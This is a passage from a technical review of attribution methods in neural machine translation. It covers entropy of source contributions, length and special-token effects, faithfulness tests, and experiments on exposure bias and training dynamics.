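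Both kinds of summary are in use. *Unsupervised Quality Estimation for Neural Machine Translation* (2020) averages the step entropies of attention weights. Guerreiro, Colombo and colleagues (2022), in *Optimal Transport for Unsupervised Hallucination Detection in Neural Machine Translation*, average the attention weights over the steps first. One of their measures is the distance of this average from a uniform distribution:

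½ Σᵢ |p̄ᵢ − 1/S|

They treat a large distance as a warning sign because attention maps that concentrate on very few tokens can strongly indicate hallucination. The distance is 0.30 for the second translation in the table and 0 for the first, so the first counts as perfectly uniform by this measure even though each of its predictions relies almost entirely on one token.

*Understanding and Detecting Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation via Model Introspection* also averages over steps first, then multiplies each average share by the number of source tokens, so that a typical token scores 1. It then finds the proportion of tokens that score above a threshold. If the threshold were 0.8, for example, all four tokens would be above the threshold in the first translation and only two in the second.

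Which entropy to use therefore depends on the hypothesis. If hallucinating models rely on a few source tokens throughout, the entropy of the average should be low. The average of the step entropies can't test this, because it is also low in an ordinary word-by-word translation. If the pattern of contributions barely changes from step to step, the Jensen–Shannon divergence should be low.

Staticity, which the same paper found to be higher in hallucinations, also measures how little the pattern changes, but it compares neighbouring stretches of the output. The divergence does not depend on the order of the steps, so it is the same whether a model alternates between two source tokens or uses one for the first half of the translation and the other for the second half.

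The same issue arises with attention heads. Suppose one head puts all its weight on the first source token and another puts all its weight on the second. Each head has an entropy of 0, but averaging their weights gives (0.5, 0.5), which has an entropy of 0.69. *Unsupervised Quality Estimation for Neural Machine Translation* computes a separate entropy for every head in every decoder layer and takes the average or the minimum. A model with six decoder layers of eight heads each has 48 such values, and the minimum describes only the head with the most concentrated attention.

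For a dataset, it is likewise best to compute the entropy within each sentence and then average the entropies. Averaging the sentences' matrices first would mix different word orders and raise the entropy.

### Sentence length

The maximum entropy is about 3.00 for a source of 20 tokens and 3.69 for one of 40, so longer sentences can have higher entropies just because they have more tokens. Voita and colleagues avoided this problem by building each test set from 1,000 sentence pairs with the same source length and the same target length, such as 20 and 23 tokens. They chose these lengths because they were among the most common in the data, and they saw the same patterns with sentences of 16, 25 and 29 tokens. *Understanding and Detecting Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation via Model Introspection* used sources of 30 tokens for its controlled comparison and cut the outputs off after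 15 tokens.

The target length matters because the source total and the entropy both change during a translation. In the English–French model of Voita and colleagues, the source total fell as the translation went on, with a large drop at the end marker. The entropy rose over roughly the first two-thirds of the sentence and then fell, but it was very high for the final punctuation mark and the end marker. These last two steps affect the average more in a short translation than in a long one.

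The entropy of the prefix's contributions is computed with the same formula and also depends on length. Voita and colleagues found that it was higher for longer prefixes and concluded that the model actually uses the longer context. Some increase is expected because the maximum entropy also rises, from 0 for a prefix of one token to ln(t − 1) for a prefix of t − 1 tokens. The increase is still evidence for their conclusion, because the entropy would soon stop rising if the model used only the last two or three words.

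Fixing the length discards most of a dataset, and the results strictly apply only to sentences of that length. A common alternative is to divide the entropy by its maximum:

Hₜ / ln S

The normalised entropy lies between 0 and 1. *Decoding the Multimodal Maze* (2025), a review of explanation methods for models that combine several kinds of input, describes this normalisation for attention weights. *DocXEval* (2026), which evaluates explanations of models that read documents, also normalises the entropy to compare samples with different numbers of features.

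Dividing by ln S removes the effect of length only if entropy grows in proportion to its maximum, ln S. Suppose one source token contributes 70% of the total and the others split the remaining 30% equally. The entropy is 1.03 with five source tokens and 1.62 with 30. Dividing by ln S gives 0.64 and 0.48. The longer sentence looks more diffuse before the correction and more concentrated after it, although the main token has the same share in both. When sentences differ in length, it therefore helps to report both entropies and the largest share.

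*Confidence through Attention* (2017), an early paper that used low attention entropy as a sign of a confident translation, summed the attention entropies of the output tokens and divided by the length of the source sentence. This roughly adjusts for the number of predictions, but not for the number of source tokens over which each prediction's attention could spread.

*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* takes the same number of top scores from each method when it compares several methods on one input. That works for its purpose, but using a fixed number for sentences of different lengths would discard more of the scores from longer sentences. In the example above, keeping only the five highest scores and rescaling them would leave the short sentence's entropy at 1.03 and reduce the long one's from 1.62 to 0.29.

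Guerreiro and colleagues match lengths more loosely. In a second measure, they compare a translation's average attention with that of good translations whose length is within a set percentage of its own. This keeps more of the data than exact matching does.

### Word pieces and special tokens

Models split rare words into pieces, and each piece has its own column. If the word that contributed 0.42 in the first example consisted of three pieces with 0.14 each, the source total would still be 0.60, but the entropy would rise from 1.01 to 1.78. The increase follows from a general rule for groups of tokens:

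H = H(groups) + Σ_g P_g H_g

Here P_g is the combined share of group g, and H_g is the entropy within the group. The three pieces have a combined share of 0.70 and a within-group entropy of ln 3 ≈ 1.10, so this group's internal split adds 0.70 × 1.10 = 0.77 to the total entropy.

Merging the pieces removes this effect. One adds the columns of a source word's pieces and averages the rows of an output word's pieces, because adding the rows would give a row that sums to more than 1. Merging matters most when two models have different vocabularies. Marian-MT's has about 50,000 tokens and mBART's about 500,000, according to Nourbakhsh and colleagues, so the two models may split the same sentence differently. This is another possible reason their entropies differ.

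The later pieces of a name often depend on the earlier ones, as in "Burtone", so averaging the rows of the output word gives a lower source total than the first piece alone. Averaging can also raise the entropy, for the same reason that averaging over steps does. For names and numbers, the first piece may be the better measure of how much the model relied on the source.

Special tokens can have an even larger effect. In mBART's attention weights, Nourbakhsh and colleagues found that the last source token received the most weight for every output token, which made the entropy low. If an end marker has 90% of the weight and nine ordinary tokens split the rest equally, the entropy is 0.54. Without the marker, the nine shares are equal and the entropy is ln 9, or 2.20, the maximum for nine tokens.

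The effect is usually smaller with LRP, but still worth checking. In *Understanding and Detecting Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation via Model Introspection*, the end marker had 11.2% of the source's share in ordinary translations, compared with the 3.3% it would get if 30 tokens shared equally. Ferrando and colleagues found that the marker had almost no share of the ALTI+ contributions in the cross-attention block they examined, so leaving it out should change little there.

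No treatment of the marker is correct in every case. The marker might carry information about the whole sentence, in which case excluding it would discard real reliance on the source. A careful study can report the results with and without it. In the row for "is", for example, excluding the marker lowers the source total from 0.70 to 0.55 and the entropy from 1.30 to 0.99. The missing 0.15 should not be added to the prefix total, so the row no longer sums to 1.

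Multilingual models also use language tags, tokens that identify a language. In the multilingual model M2M, Ferrando and colleagues observed that the tags contributed almost constantly to each output token, except for proper nouns and words borrowed from English, where the contribution dropped. They suggest that the tag is less necessary for words that appear in many languages. A source-side tag adds to the source total but carries none of the text's content, and a target-side tag adds to the prefix total. A comparison between a multilingual and a bilingual model should therefore exclude the tags or list them separately.

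### Forced or free decoding

The last choice is which translation to analyse. In forced decoding, the researcher supplies the translation, usually a human reference, and the model computes each prediction from the prefix of that translation. In free decoding, the model generates the translation itself.

Forced decoding makes models easier to compare because every model gets the same sentences, prefixes and lengths. But it may measure how a model responds to wording it would never have produced. Free decoding reflects normal use, but output lengths differ between models. Selecting outputs of equal length can mean testing the models on different sentences, which could create or hide a difference between them.

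The two modes can't be mixed within one comparison. Voita and colleagues found a higher source total and a lower entropy with the model's own translations than with references, so a difference in mode alone can look like a difference between models. They saw the same effects of training data in both modes, which makes those findings more convincing. To study a hallucination, the researcher has to use the model's own output, because a reference prefix would replace the text whose origin is in question.

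## Testing whether the scores reflect the model

Any errors in the scores carry over to the source total and the entropy. Nobody knows the true contributions, so researchers test for properties that good scores should have. They compare the scores with human word alignments, remove the tokens with the highest scores, pass the scores to another model, or check whether several methods agree. A method can do well on one test and badly on another.

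### Agreement with human word alignment

To compare a contribution matrix with human alignments, researchers usually link each output token to the source token with the highest score. The annotators mark some links as sure and others as merely possible. If A is the set of links from the method, S the set of sure links, and P the set of all annotated links, the alignment error rate is

AER = 1 − (|A ∩ S| + |A ∩ P|) / (|A| + |S|)

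A rate of 0 is perfect. For "Anna is not sleeping", suppose the annotators mark three links as sure ("Anna" to "Anna", "nicht" to "not", "schläft" to "sleeping") and one as possible ("schläft" to "is"). Suppose a method finds the same links, except that it links "not" to the end marker instead of "nicht". Two of its four links are in S and three are in P, so its error rate is 1 − 5/7, or about 29%. The invented matrix for this sentence would score 0, although no model produced it.

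In the ALTI+ paper, Ferrando and colleagues used 508 German–English sentence pairs and averaged the results over five models trained from different random starting points. The error rate was 47.7% for attention weights, 41.4% for the lengths of the weighted vectors and 38.8% for the ALTI+ contributions. Adding the residual connection and normalisation to the vector lengths did not help (42.5%). The standard deviations were between 0.8 and 1.7 points, so ALTI+'s lead is modest but probably real.

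This comparison covers only the cross-attention of the fifth of six decoder layers, chosen because the second-to-last layer tends to learn word alignment. It supports the distance measure within one block but does not test the multiplication across layers or the split between source and prefix, so it is not evidence for ALTI+'s source totals.

Comparing the scores with human word alignments tests whether they are plausible, and a faithful method can fail that test. Ferrando and Costa-jussà classified the errors of the attention weights in the layer that aligned best. About 61% of the errors linked a word to the end marker or the final full stop. Such a link is wrong as a translation, but it correctly indicates that the model was skipping the source. With forced decoding, the scores may also explain the word the model prefers, while the annotators aligned the word in the human translation.

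Some target words have no counterpart in the source. Li, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods for Neural Machine Translation*, found that annotators had left between 4.7% and 9.2% of the target words unaligned in three test sets. For example, the English version of a sentence about crowded airfields and delayed flights contains "as a result of", but the Chinese has no such phrase. The error rate skips these words, although they are among the most interesting for studying the influence of the prefix.

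The error rate also depends only on which token scores highest. Shares of (0.98, 0.01, 0.01) and (0.40, 0.30, 0.30) produce the same link, but their entropies are 0.11 and 1.09.

### Removing the highest-scored tokens

If the scores reflect the model, removing the tokens with the highest scores should change a prediction more than removing other tokens. The reverse test keeps only the highest-scored tokens and checks whether the model still makes the same prediction. *SyntaxShap* (2024) applies the reverse test to language models. It keeps a fixed percentage of the words, those with the highest scores, replaces the rest with an empty token or random words, and measures the change in the predicted word's probability.

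For a translation model, a deletion test with a random control could work as follows:

1. Let the model translate each sentence, and record the probability of every output token.
2. For each output token, mask the k source tokens with the highest scores, keep the prefix fixed, and record how far the probability falls.
3. Mask k randomly chosen source tokens instead. Repeat this ten times and average the falls.
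4. Subtract the random fall from the fall in step 2, and average the difference over all output tokens.
5. Repeat the test with other values of k and another way of removing tokens.

Suppose that masking "schläft" lowers the probability of "sleeping" from 0.90 to 0.05, a fall of 0.85, and that masking a random source token lowers it to 0.60 on average, a fall of 0.30. Only the difference of 0.55 supports the scores, because damage to any part of the sentence would have caused some of the fall.

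*Towards Understanding Neural Machine Translation with Word Importance* used a random control of this kind, but measured the quality of the whole translation instead of single probabilities. It added up each source word's integrated gradients over the translation and then disturbed up to five words per sentence. On Chinese–English, disturbing the five top-scored words lowered BLEU by over 4 points more than disturbing five random ones, and by about 1 point more than disturbing the words with the highest attention weights. The methods ranked in the same order whether the researchers deleted the words, set their embeddings to zero or replaced them with other words of the same part of speech, and the order held in all six translation directions they tried.

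This is fairly good evidence that integrated gradients find the source words that matter to a translation. It is weaker evidence that any single row of the matrix is accurate, because the test uses only the sums over all output tokens.

The same experiments show a limit of scoring each word by how much BLEU falls when that word alone is masked. This ranking worked best for choosing one word to mask, but integrated gradients did better for choosing two or more. One would expect this when the effects of words overlap.

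### Sentences unlike the training data

Part of the damage in a deletion test may come from the model's response to unusual input. For example, Vafa, Blei and colleagues (2021) report in *Rationales for Sequential Predictions* that when the language model GPT-2 receives only the token "the", in any position but the first, its top prediction for the next word is also "the". A random control only partly solves this problem, because a sentence without its verb may be more unusual input than one without an article.

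Li and colleagues show that the problem can change which method wins. In their main experiments, they kept only the highest-scored source token and the highest-scored prefix token for each prediction. They gave these two tokens to the original model with everything else masked. They also trained small substitute networks to predict the original model's output from the two tokens alone. Low perplexity means that the chosen tokens were informative. These are their German–English results for a Transformer trained on the larger dataset:

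| Method | Perplexity, original model | Perplexity, trained substitute | Alignment error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | 1,118 | 5.4 | 34.1% |
| Gradient length | 2,828 | 15.1 | 48.1% |
| Attention weights | 1,862 | 17.0 | 48.7% |
| Input × gradient | 6,678 | 197 | 73.5% |

With the original model, attention comes second and gradient length third, but the substitute reverses them. The substitute's ranking is more believable because the perplexities in the first column are so high that the original model was close to useless on these inputs. Substitutes also gave more stable rankings when Li and colleagues resampled a Chinese–English test set at its full size. The ranking was the same in every sample with the substitutes, but in only 75% of them with the original model.

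However, the substitute is a different model and may use the tokens in ways the original does not. Using it also gives higher scores to methods that choose tokens more regularly. On a smaller German–English dataset, deletion produced 1.62 million distinct combinations of chosen tokens and output word, compared with 2.62 million for input × gradient. Li and colleagues suggest this as a possible reason for deletion's success. If the original model behaved irregularly, a faithful method would have to choose tokens irregularly too, and would score worse.

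Vafa and colleagues changed the model instead. They trained it a little further on sentences with random tokens missing, to get it used to incomplete inputs. Its predictions on complete inputs did not get worse. Strictly, the test then applies to the retrained model, which might rely on its input differently from the original.

With this model, they looked for the smallest set of tokens that is enough for each prediction. Their search starts with no tokens, repeatedly adds the one that most increases the output word's probability, and stops when that word becomes the model's first choice. On German–English, the sets contained 4.9 source tokens on average. When they added tokens in the order of their attention or gradient scores, the model needed between 10.2 and 13.2. Even so, the token ranked first by attention averaged over all layers matched the human alignment 66% of the time, compared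 with 64% for the first token chosen by the search. The established methods therefore seem better at finding the most important token than at ranking the rest.

Vafa and colleagues also devised a test in which some tokens should be irrelevant. They joined two unrelated source sentences and joined the model's translations of them. The model had translated each sentence separately, so a good method should explain each translation without using any tokens from the other source sentence. The average number of source tokens from the wrong sentence was 6.25 for input × gradient, 2.08 for integrated gradients, 0.58 for attention over all layers, 0.40 for gradient length and 0.12 for the search.

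This test comes closer than the others to having a known right answer. But the encoder mixes the joined sentences, so the model may really have used some tokens from the wrong sentence. A method that needs larger sets of tokens also has more chances to include tokens from that sentence.

Researchers can change the attention weights instead of the words, which keeps the sentence intact. *Interrogating the Explanatory Power of Attention in Neural Machine Translation* (2019) shows that two very different sets of weights can lead to the same prediction, so the weights alone cannot explain it.

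### Usefulness to another model

Another approach is to give the scores to a second model and see whether they help it. In 2025, Nourbakhsh and colleagues computed attribution maps, which are contribution matrices for the source tokens only, with existing translation models. They kept only the highest score in each row and multiplied the result into the encoder's self-attention in new models, which they trained from scratch on 200,000 sentence pairs per language pair. The new models received the maps both in training and at test time. The BLEU scores were:

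| Language pair | No map | Saliency | Attention | Value zeroing | Matching parts of speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French–English | 28.8 | 30.0 | 40.0 | 40.0 | 43.5 |
| Spanish–Italian | 29.1 | 29.1 | 36.7 | 38.4 | 40.6 |
| German–English | 16.9 | 16.7 | 22.4 | 23.7 | 21.1 |
| English–Danish | 13.9 | 15.4 | 38.7 | 26.4 | 21.9 |

Gains of 10 points or more are very large for machine translation, and the way the researchers computed the maps probably explains much of the improvement. They used both the source and the human reference translation to compute each map, even for the test sentences, so the map contains information about the translation that the new model has to produce. If the reference is "Anna is not sleeping", the map covers four output words and links the third to "nicht". A model that can use this information would avoid "Anna is awake", which is a reasonable translation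 but would lose BLEU points for differing from the reference.

The last column supports this explanation. Nourbakhsh and colleagues made its maps by entering a 1 wherever a source word and a reference word had the same part of speech, and a 0 elsewhere. These maps contain no information about how any translation model works, yet they beat every attribution method in French–English and Spanish–Italian. A large gain is therefore not evidence that a map is faithful.

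The 2026 study by Nourbakhsh and colleagues was larger. It tested eight attribution methods on three language pairs, using two existing models, Marian-MT and mBART, as teachers to supply the maps. The students, new models that learned with these maps, had the same design as Marian-MT and trained on 220,000 sentence pairs. This time the researchers kept the full range of scores and tried four ways of combining them with the student's attention, of which multiplication usually worked best.

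They describe the setting openly as an oracle, meaning that the student has access to information about the answer, and treat the scores only as a way to rank the methods. In a second version, the student had to reproduce the teacher's own translation, and the maps came from that translation. This is closer to a test of faithfulness because the target is now the teacher's behaviour. These are the BLEU scores for French–English with Marian-MT as the teacher and multiplication:

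| Maps | Predicting the human reference | Predicting the teacher's output |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.0 | 53.4 |
| Attention | 55.8 | 82.9 |
| Value zeroing | 54.1 | 83.0 |
| Layer gradient × activation | 42.1 | 76.5 |
| Integrated gradients | 40.1 | 75.8 |
| Saliency | 37.9 | 73.4 |
| DeepLIFT | 37.7 | 62.9 |
| Input × gradient | 37.6 | 62.2 |
| GradientSHAP | 33.5 | 58.7 |

The second version still leaks the answer, since the student receives a map of the translation it must predict. Nourbakhsh and colleagues also tried random maps, which lowered BLEU by 2 to 3 points, and nearly diagonal maps, which lowered it by 3 to 4. These controls show that the gains depend on meaningful maps, but they cannot rule out leakage, because a random map contains no information about the word order of the reference.

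The large gains came from using the maps in the encoder's self-attention, which links source tokens only to each other. In cross-attention, which links source tokens to output tokens as the maps do, they mostly made translations worse, and the best French–English result was a gain of 4.7 points with integrated gradients. Nourbakhsh and colleagues suggest that the maps help in the encoder because it processes everything at once, which makes information about future output words available from the start. If they are right, the gains depend on this leaked information.

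Pruthi, Bansal and colleagues (2020) designed the test in *Evaluating Explanations* to keep explanations from revealing the answer. Their student models also learn to imitate a teacher, but they see the explanations only during training. Otherwise, even a meaningless explanation could reveal the answer, for example by highlighting the first token for a negative review and the second for a positive one. On text classification, attention and integrated gradients helped students most, while plain gradients and LIME helped least. Integrated gradients thus did much better relative to attention than in the translation studies. The tasks differ too much to say that the leak caused the change, but a translation study that withheld the maps at test time could show whether it did.

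Even without a leak, maps that help a student may not reflect the model faithfully. A student learns most from maps that suit its own design, and attention maps suit a Transformer. Nourbakhsh and colleagues provide some evidence of this. They trained another small Transformer to reproduce each method's maps from the source and translation. The better it reproduced a method's three highest-scored source tokens for each output token, the more that method's maps had helped the students, with correlations between 0.88 and 0.97.

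### Agreement between methods

The choice of method matters because the methods often give their top scores to different positions. Nourbakhsh and colleagues measured how often these positions matched in a 2025 study. Attention and value zeroing shared 57% to 67% of their top-scoring positions, depending on the language pair. Attention and saliency shared 22% to 25%, and value zeroing and saliency only 14% to 16%. The agreement between attention and value zeroing is weak evidence that either is right. Value zeroing removes vectors that the attention weights have scaled, so the two methods can make the same errors.

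Attribution methods agree no better in text classification. Pruthi and colleagues compared the top 10% of tokens from seven methods in sentiment analysis. Random choices would overlap by 10%. The highest overlap was 49%, between integrated gradients and a closely related method that works on an internal layer. Attention and gradient length overlapped by 30%, and LIME overlapped with the other methods by only 11% to 16%.

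Disagreement between methods does not show which one is wrong. *A Song of (Dis)agreement* (2022) found low rank correlations between methods, especially on a Transformer, and argues against using them as a test. If established methods disagree with each other, a new method's disagreement with them is weak evidence that it is wrong. The correlation also depends on how many tokens one compares. A correlation over all tokens includes the order of many scores near zero, which may be noise. Comparing only the top k tokens avoids this, but *Dynamic Top-k Estimation Consolidates Disagreement between Feature Attribution Methods* (2023) notes that how to select k is an open question.

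Two methods can agree on the most important token and have very different entropies, or disagree on it and have the same entropy, since entropy doesn't depend on which token has which share. Researchers therefore can't tell from the overlap figures how far the entropies differ, and have to compare the entropies directly.

An entropy calculated from one attribution method describes that method's scores, which may not reflect the model. Before claiming that one model draws on the source more narrowly than another, a researcher should at least find a difference in the same direction with a second method that works differently. LRP and ALTI+ would be a reasonable pair, although both discard negative evidence. If the two methods give conflicting results, the data do not show which model draws on the source more narrowly, even if the difference is statistically significant under each method.

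### Testing the entropy

No published study appears to have tested directly whether the entropy of source contributions reflects how widely a model draws on its source. The closest evidence is from a 2026 study by Nourbakhsh and colleagues, in which the three methods whose maps helped students most when Marian-MT was the teacher also had the lowest entropies. But this compares methods with each other, and doesn't show whether a low-entropy prediction within one method depends on fewer tokens.

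The pattern did not hold when mBART was the teacher. Its attention had low entropy because it put heavy weight on the last source token, yet value zeroing helped students more than attention did. When the researchers added the attention maps to the student's own attention instead of multiplying the two, German–English BLEU fell by about 1 point.

The study also gives a reason to doubt that an attribution method's usefulness could ever validate the entropy computed from its scores. BLEU gains followed how well a Transformer could reproduce the top three tokens, but had only a weak and unstable relation to how well it reproduced the whole distribution. The entropy depends on the whole distribution, including the many small shares. Existing tests check these small shares least, and the results of Vafa and colleagues suggest that attribution methods may estimate them poorly.

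One could test the scores directly with existing tools by sorting predictions by entropy and masking their source tokens one at a time, from the highest score down. If the entropy reflects how the model uses the source, low-entropy predictions should lose most of their probability after the first token or two are masked, while high-entropy predictions should decline gradually. The test would need to compare predictions with similar total source contributions and sentence lengths, and use random masking as a control. One could also check whether the entropy predicts the size of the smallest set of source tokens sufficient for the prediction.

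Redundant tokens, such as the two forms of the number in "500 (five hundred)", would complicate both tests. A model may use both forms, which raises the entropy, but need only one, so both tests could make a correct entropy value look wrong. Testing on artificial sentences, where the researcher controls how many source words determine each output word, would avoid some of this ambiguity.

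## Comparing prefixes, training methods and languages

Errors in individual scores matter less in a comparison, because errors that affect both sides equally cancel out. In *Source and Target Contributions to NMT Predictions*, a blog post about the LRP experiments, Voita (2020) warns that LRP can be inaccurate for a single prediction and may underestimate small contributions. The team therefore averaged over many sentences and compared the averages across conditions, without claiming that the source contributes any particular percentage.

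These experiments are still the fullest set of comparisons of this kind. Voita and colleagues trained base-size Transformers on random subsets of WMT14, a public English–French dataset, with between 1 million and 30 million sentence pairs. Each comparison follows the same steps:

1. Change one thing, such as the prefix, the training method or the amount of training data.
2. Take 1,000 sentence pairs of equal length for each condition.
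3. Compute the LRP contributions at every output step, and from them the source total and the entropy.
4. Average both over the 1,000 pairs, separately for each step, and compare the resulting curves.

Keeping the steps separate matters because a change can raise the source total in one part of the sentence and lower it in another.

### Position in the sentence

The first curves are for a model trained on 1 million pairs. The source total falls towards the end marker, and the entropy peaks about two-thirds of the way through but is very high for the last two tokens. These changes with position are why the sentences had to be of equal length. Voita and colleagues attribute the falling source total to the growing prefix, which makes it clearer which source tokens to use next and gives the model more text to stay consistent with.

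Some of the fall in the source's share would happen anyway, because the prefix gains a token at every step. If all input tokens contributed equally, a source of 20 tokens would contribute 20/21 of the total (about 95%) at the second step and 20/42 (about 48%) at the twenty-third. A falling curve is therefore weak evidence about how the model works unless it differs clearly from this baseline.

The prefix is only one token longer at the end marker than at the step before, so its length can't explain the large drop in the source's contribution. The model seems to end the sentence based mainly on what it has already written. Voita and colleagues suggest that the high entropy at this step means ending a sentence requires broad context. This makes sense because whether anything is left to translate depends on the whole source. But the entropy is less reliable here because the source's contribution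 is small.

Position may also partly explain why the entropy rises and then falls over the rest of the sentence. A word near either end of the source has fewer neighbours that can help to translate it than a word in the middle. This would put the peak near the middle, but the measured peak comes later.

Voita and colleagues also compared the influence of tokens at different source positions. Besides the end-of-sentence token, the final punctuation mark and the last content word had more influence than other tokens. Among the remaining tokens, earlier ones had more influence than later ones. Voita and colleagues suggest that this is because English and French have similar word order, and leave pairs such as English–Japanese to future work. Similar word order alone doesn't seem enough to explain the pattern, since each source word would then matter mostly for its own translation. For early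 words to have more influence overall, they would also have to stay useful for later parts of the output.

### Human, model-written and random prefixes

For the same model, prefixes taken from its own translations give a higher source total and a lower entropy than prefixes taken from human references. Voita and colleagues think this is because the model's translations are easier. Earlier studies had found that machine translations contain fewer rare words, have simpler syntax and stay closer to the source's word order.

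Familiarity could produce the same result. A reference often contains a word that the model would not have generated, and the model then has to continue a text that is slightly less probable under the model than its own translation. Prefixes written by a different translation model could help separate familiarity from simplicity, because they would be about as simple as the model's own translations but less familiar. The two test sets may also contain different source sentences.

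For the random prefixes, Voita and colleagues shuffled the target sentences, pairing each source with a fluent but unrelated French sentence. The total source contribution fell sharply at every position, even after a single random token. The entropy was high and roughly constant throughout the sentence.

They interpret this as a tendency to fall into a hallucination mode, in which the model ignores the source and continues the prefix as a language model would. Earlier evidence was mixed, since one study found that language models can recover from a distorted prefix and generate reasonable text. But the LRP experiment gives the model little chance to recover, because it supplies the random sentence at every step and the model never continues from a word it generated itself.

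The results may also be reasonable for an impossible task. Suppose the source is "Anna schläft nicht" and the prefix is "The museum opens at". Any fluent next word has to be a time, and no German token supplies one. The source total should then be low, and the entropy should be high because no source token is more relevant than the others. The experiment shows that an unrelated prefix can outweigh the source, but it doesn't show how often this happens in normal use or whether real hallucinations have the same pattern.

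### Exposure bias

In ordinary training, the model predicts each word of a human translation from the words before it in that translation, so the prefix is always correct. In use, the model continues its own output, which may contain mistakes. This mismatch is called exposure bias. Training on only correct prefixes doesn't teach the model to rely less on wrong ones, so it might follow a wrong prefix instead of returning to the source.

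Researchers were still debating how much exposure bias matters in practice when Wang and Sennrich (2020) published *On Exposure Bias, Hallucination and Domain Shift in Neural Machine Translation*. Using three datasets, they tested models on kinds of text that differed from the training data and concluded that exposure bias was partly to blame for the models' hallucinations. Minimum risk training, which avoids exposure bias, reduced the hallucinations. Wang and Sennrich did not measure whether their models relied too much on the prefix, so Voita and colleagues used LRP to measure this kind of reliance.

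Minimum risk training scores whole translations that the model has written itself. It minimises

R(θ) = Σ₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ Σ_ỹ P(ỹ | x, θ) Δ(ỹ, y)

where θ stands for the model's parameters, x is a source sentence, y is its reference and ỹ is a candidate translation. Δ is a penalty for differing from the reference, here the negative of a sentence-level BLEU score. The model lowers R by making good candidates more probable and bad ones less probable.

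Voita and colleagues sampled 50 translations per sentence and added the reference, because it is impossible to list every possible translation. They also raised each probability P to the power α = 0.005 and rescaled the results to sum to 1. The small exponent makes the candidates count almost equally. For example, a candidate with a log probability of −10 is about 10 trillion times as probable as one with −40, but after this step it has only 1.16 times the weight.

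Word dropout is a simpler method. During training, Voita and colleagues replaced 10% of the tokens with random ones. Replacing target tokens exposes the model to some wrong prefixes. Source-side replacement serves as a comparison because it does not have this effect.

### What the training methods changed

Compared with ordinary training, the methods had these effects:

| Method | Source total, own translations | Source total, random prefixes | Entropy, random prefixes |
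|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum risk training | Lower | Higher, by the most | Lower |
| Dropout on the target side | Little change | Higher | Higher |
| Dropout on the source side | Little change | Higher, by the least | Higher |

The results for random prefixes are as expected if exposure bias makes models rely too much on the prefix. Minimum risk training, which is meant to remove exposure bias completely, had the largest effect, followed by target-side dropout.

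When the prefixes were the model's own translations, minimum risk training lowered the source total, mostly at the beginning and end of the sentence. Voita and colleagues call the direction of this change unexpected and do not explain it. So the claim that minimum risk training makes a model rely more on the source holds for random prefixes but not for normal translation. One possible reason for the difference is that the method rewards whole sentences, which may train the model to keep its output more consistent with what it has already generated. Another is that the translations used as prefixes may differ between the models.

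Even for random prefixes, exposure bias may not fully explain the results. Source-side dropout, which does not address exposure bias, also raised the source total a little, so some of the benefit may come from training on noisy text in general. Minimum risk training also makes other changes that could contribute. It optimises BLEU instead of the probability of each word, and it adds roughly one pass through the data to a model that has already finished ordinary training. Giving the ordinary model the same amount of extra training would be a useful control.

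The entropy results for dropout need some caution because they come from Voita's blog post of October 2020, which predates the correction of the LRP code. The post describes both kinds of dropout as teaching the model to use broader context, but in the corrected paper, target-side dropout lowers the entropy when the prefixes are the model's own translations. The post also says that the results for both types of prefix support the exposure bias hypothesis, whereas the corrected paper reports a lower source total for minimum risk training with these same prefixes. The correction may therefore have changed some of the curves.

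If the older result for random prefixes still holds, target-side dropout raises both the total source contribution and the entropy. The model then relies more on the source but spreads this reliance over more tokens, as it might if it were comparing an unreliable prefix with the whole source sentence. So high entropy is not a sign that a model relies little on the source. The changes during training, described below, support the same conclusion and don't depend on the blog post.

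The project's code page, *Analyzing Source and Target Contribution to NMT Predictions*, describes minimum risk training as very slow and very unstable. Training worked with a learning rate that rose for 900 batches and then stayed constant for 500. Each update combined the gradients of 400 small batches, and combining fewer did not work well.

### More training data

Voita and colleagues compared models trained on 1, 2.5, 5, 10, 20 and 30 million sentence pairs. With more data, the source total was generally higher, and the entropy was lower at every step for both the source and the prefix. The researchers conclude that a model trained on more data learns to use the source more and to be more confident about which tokens matter.

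Over roughly the first 80% of the translation, the models trained on more data relied more on the source, but at the last positions they relied more on the prefix. An average over the whole sentence would have hidden this reversal. Perhaps a better model can predict the end of a sentence more easily from what it has already written.

Easier text probably does not explain these results. All the models processed the same kind of human references, so the text did not get easier as the training data grew. The pattern was also the same when each model received its own translations, which rules out the possibility that models trained on more data just found the references more familiar. The larger training subsets did not contain a different kind of text, because all the subsets were random samples from one dataset.

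A more serious alternative explanation is the length of training. Voita and colleagues trained every model until it stopped improving, which took about 57,000 batches with 1 million sentence pairs and about 600,000 with 5 million or more. The batches for the larger datasets were also twice as big, at about 32,000 source tokens instead of 16,000. The models trained on the larger datasets therefore processed about 21 times as much text, counting repetitions. To separate the effects of dataset size and training length, one could compare the models after the same number of equally large batches, or check how the contributions of the 30-million-pair model change between 57,000 and 600,000 batches.

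The models with 5 to 30 million pairs all trained for about the same number of batches, so differences among them are better evidence for an effect of data than differences between them and the model with 1 million pairs.

### Changes during training

Voita and colleagues also measured the model trained on 1 million pairs at many points during its training. They used the Kullback–Leibler divergence to compare the token contributions at each point with those of the finished model. After about 12,000 of 57,000 batches, the contributions were already distributed over the input tokens almost as they would be at the end.

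Before reaching this final state, the source total and the entropy both fell, then rose, quickly at first and later very slowly. The early positions in the sentence changed most, and at the end of the initial fall they were also where the model predicted the correct word most often.

In the blog post, Voita guessed that the entropy falls at first because the model is learning something simple, such as word-by-word translation. Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2021), in *Language Modeling, Lexical Translation, Reordering*, looked at the translations themselves and found a different order of events. They repeated the measurements for English–Russian and English–German and saw the same changes of direction. This table combines the contributions with what the models were writing at the time:

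| Period | Source total | Entropy | Translations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of training | Falls | Falls | Frequent words, then frequent phrases |
| Rapid improvement | Rises quickly | Rises | Increasingly correct, close to word-by-word |
| Slow refinement | Changes little | Changes little | Similar quality, more changes in word order |

For the first 500 updates, the English–Russian model generated only the ten most common tokens of the target language. It then progressed to common phrases and sentences with little connection to the source. Only later, while the entropy of source contributions was rising, did it produce output that resembled word-by-word translation.

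At the end of the initial fall, a model therefore has lower entropy than it does when fully trained, although it translates far worse, so low entropy alone can't show that one model is better than another. The source total helps distinguish this early stage from the effect of more data, because it is also low at this point, whereas the models with more data had low entropy and a high source total. Both measures later rise, which is clear evidence that a model can come to rely more on the source while drawing on it more broadly.

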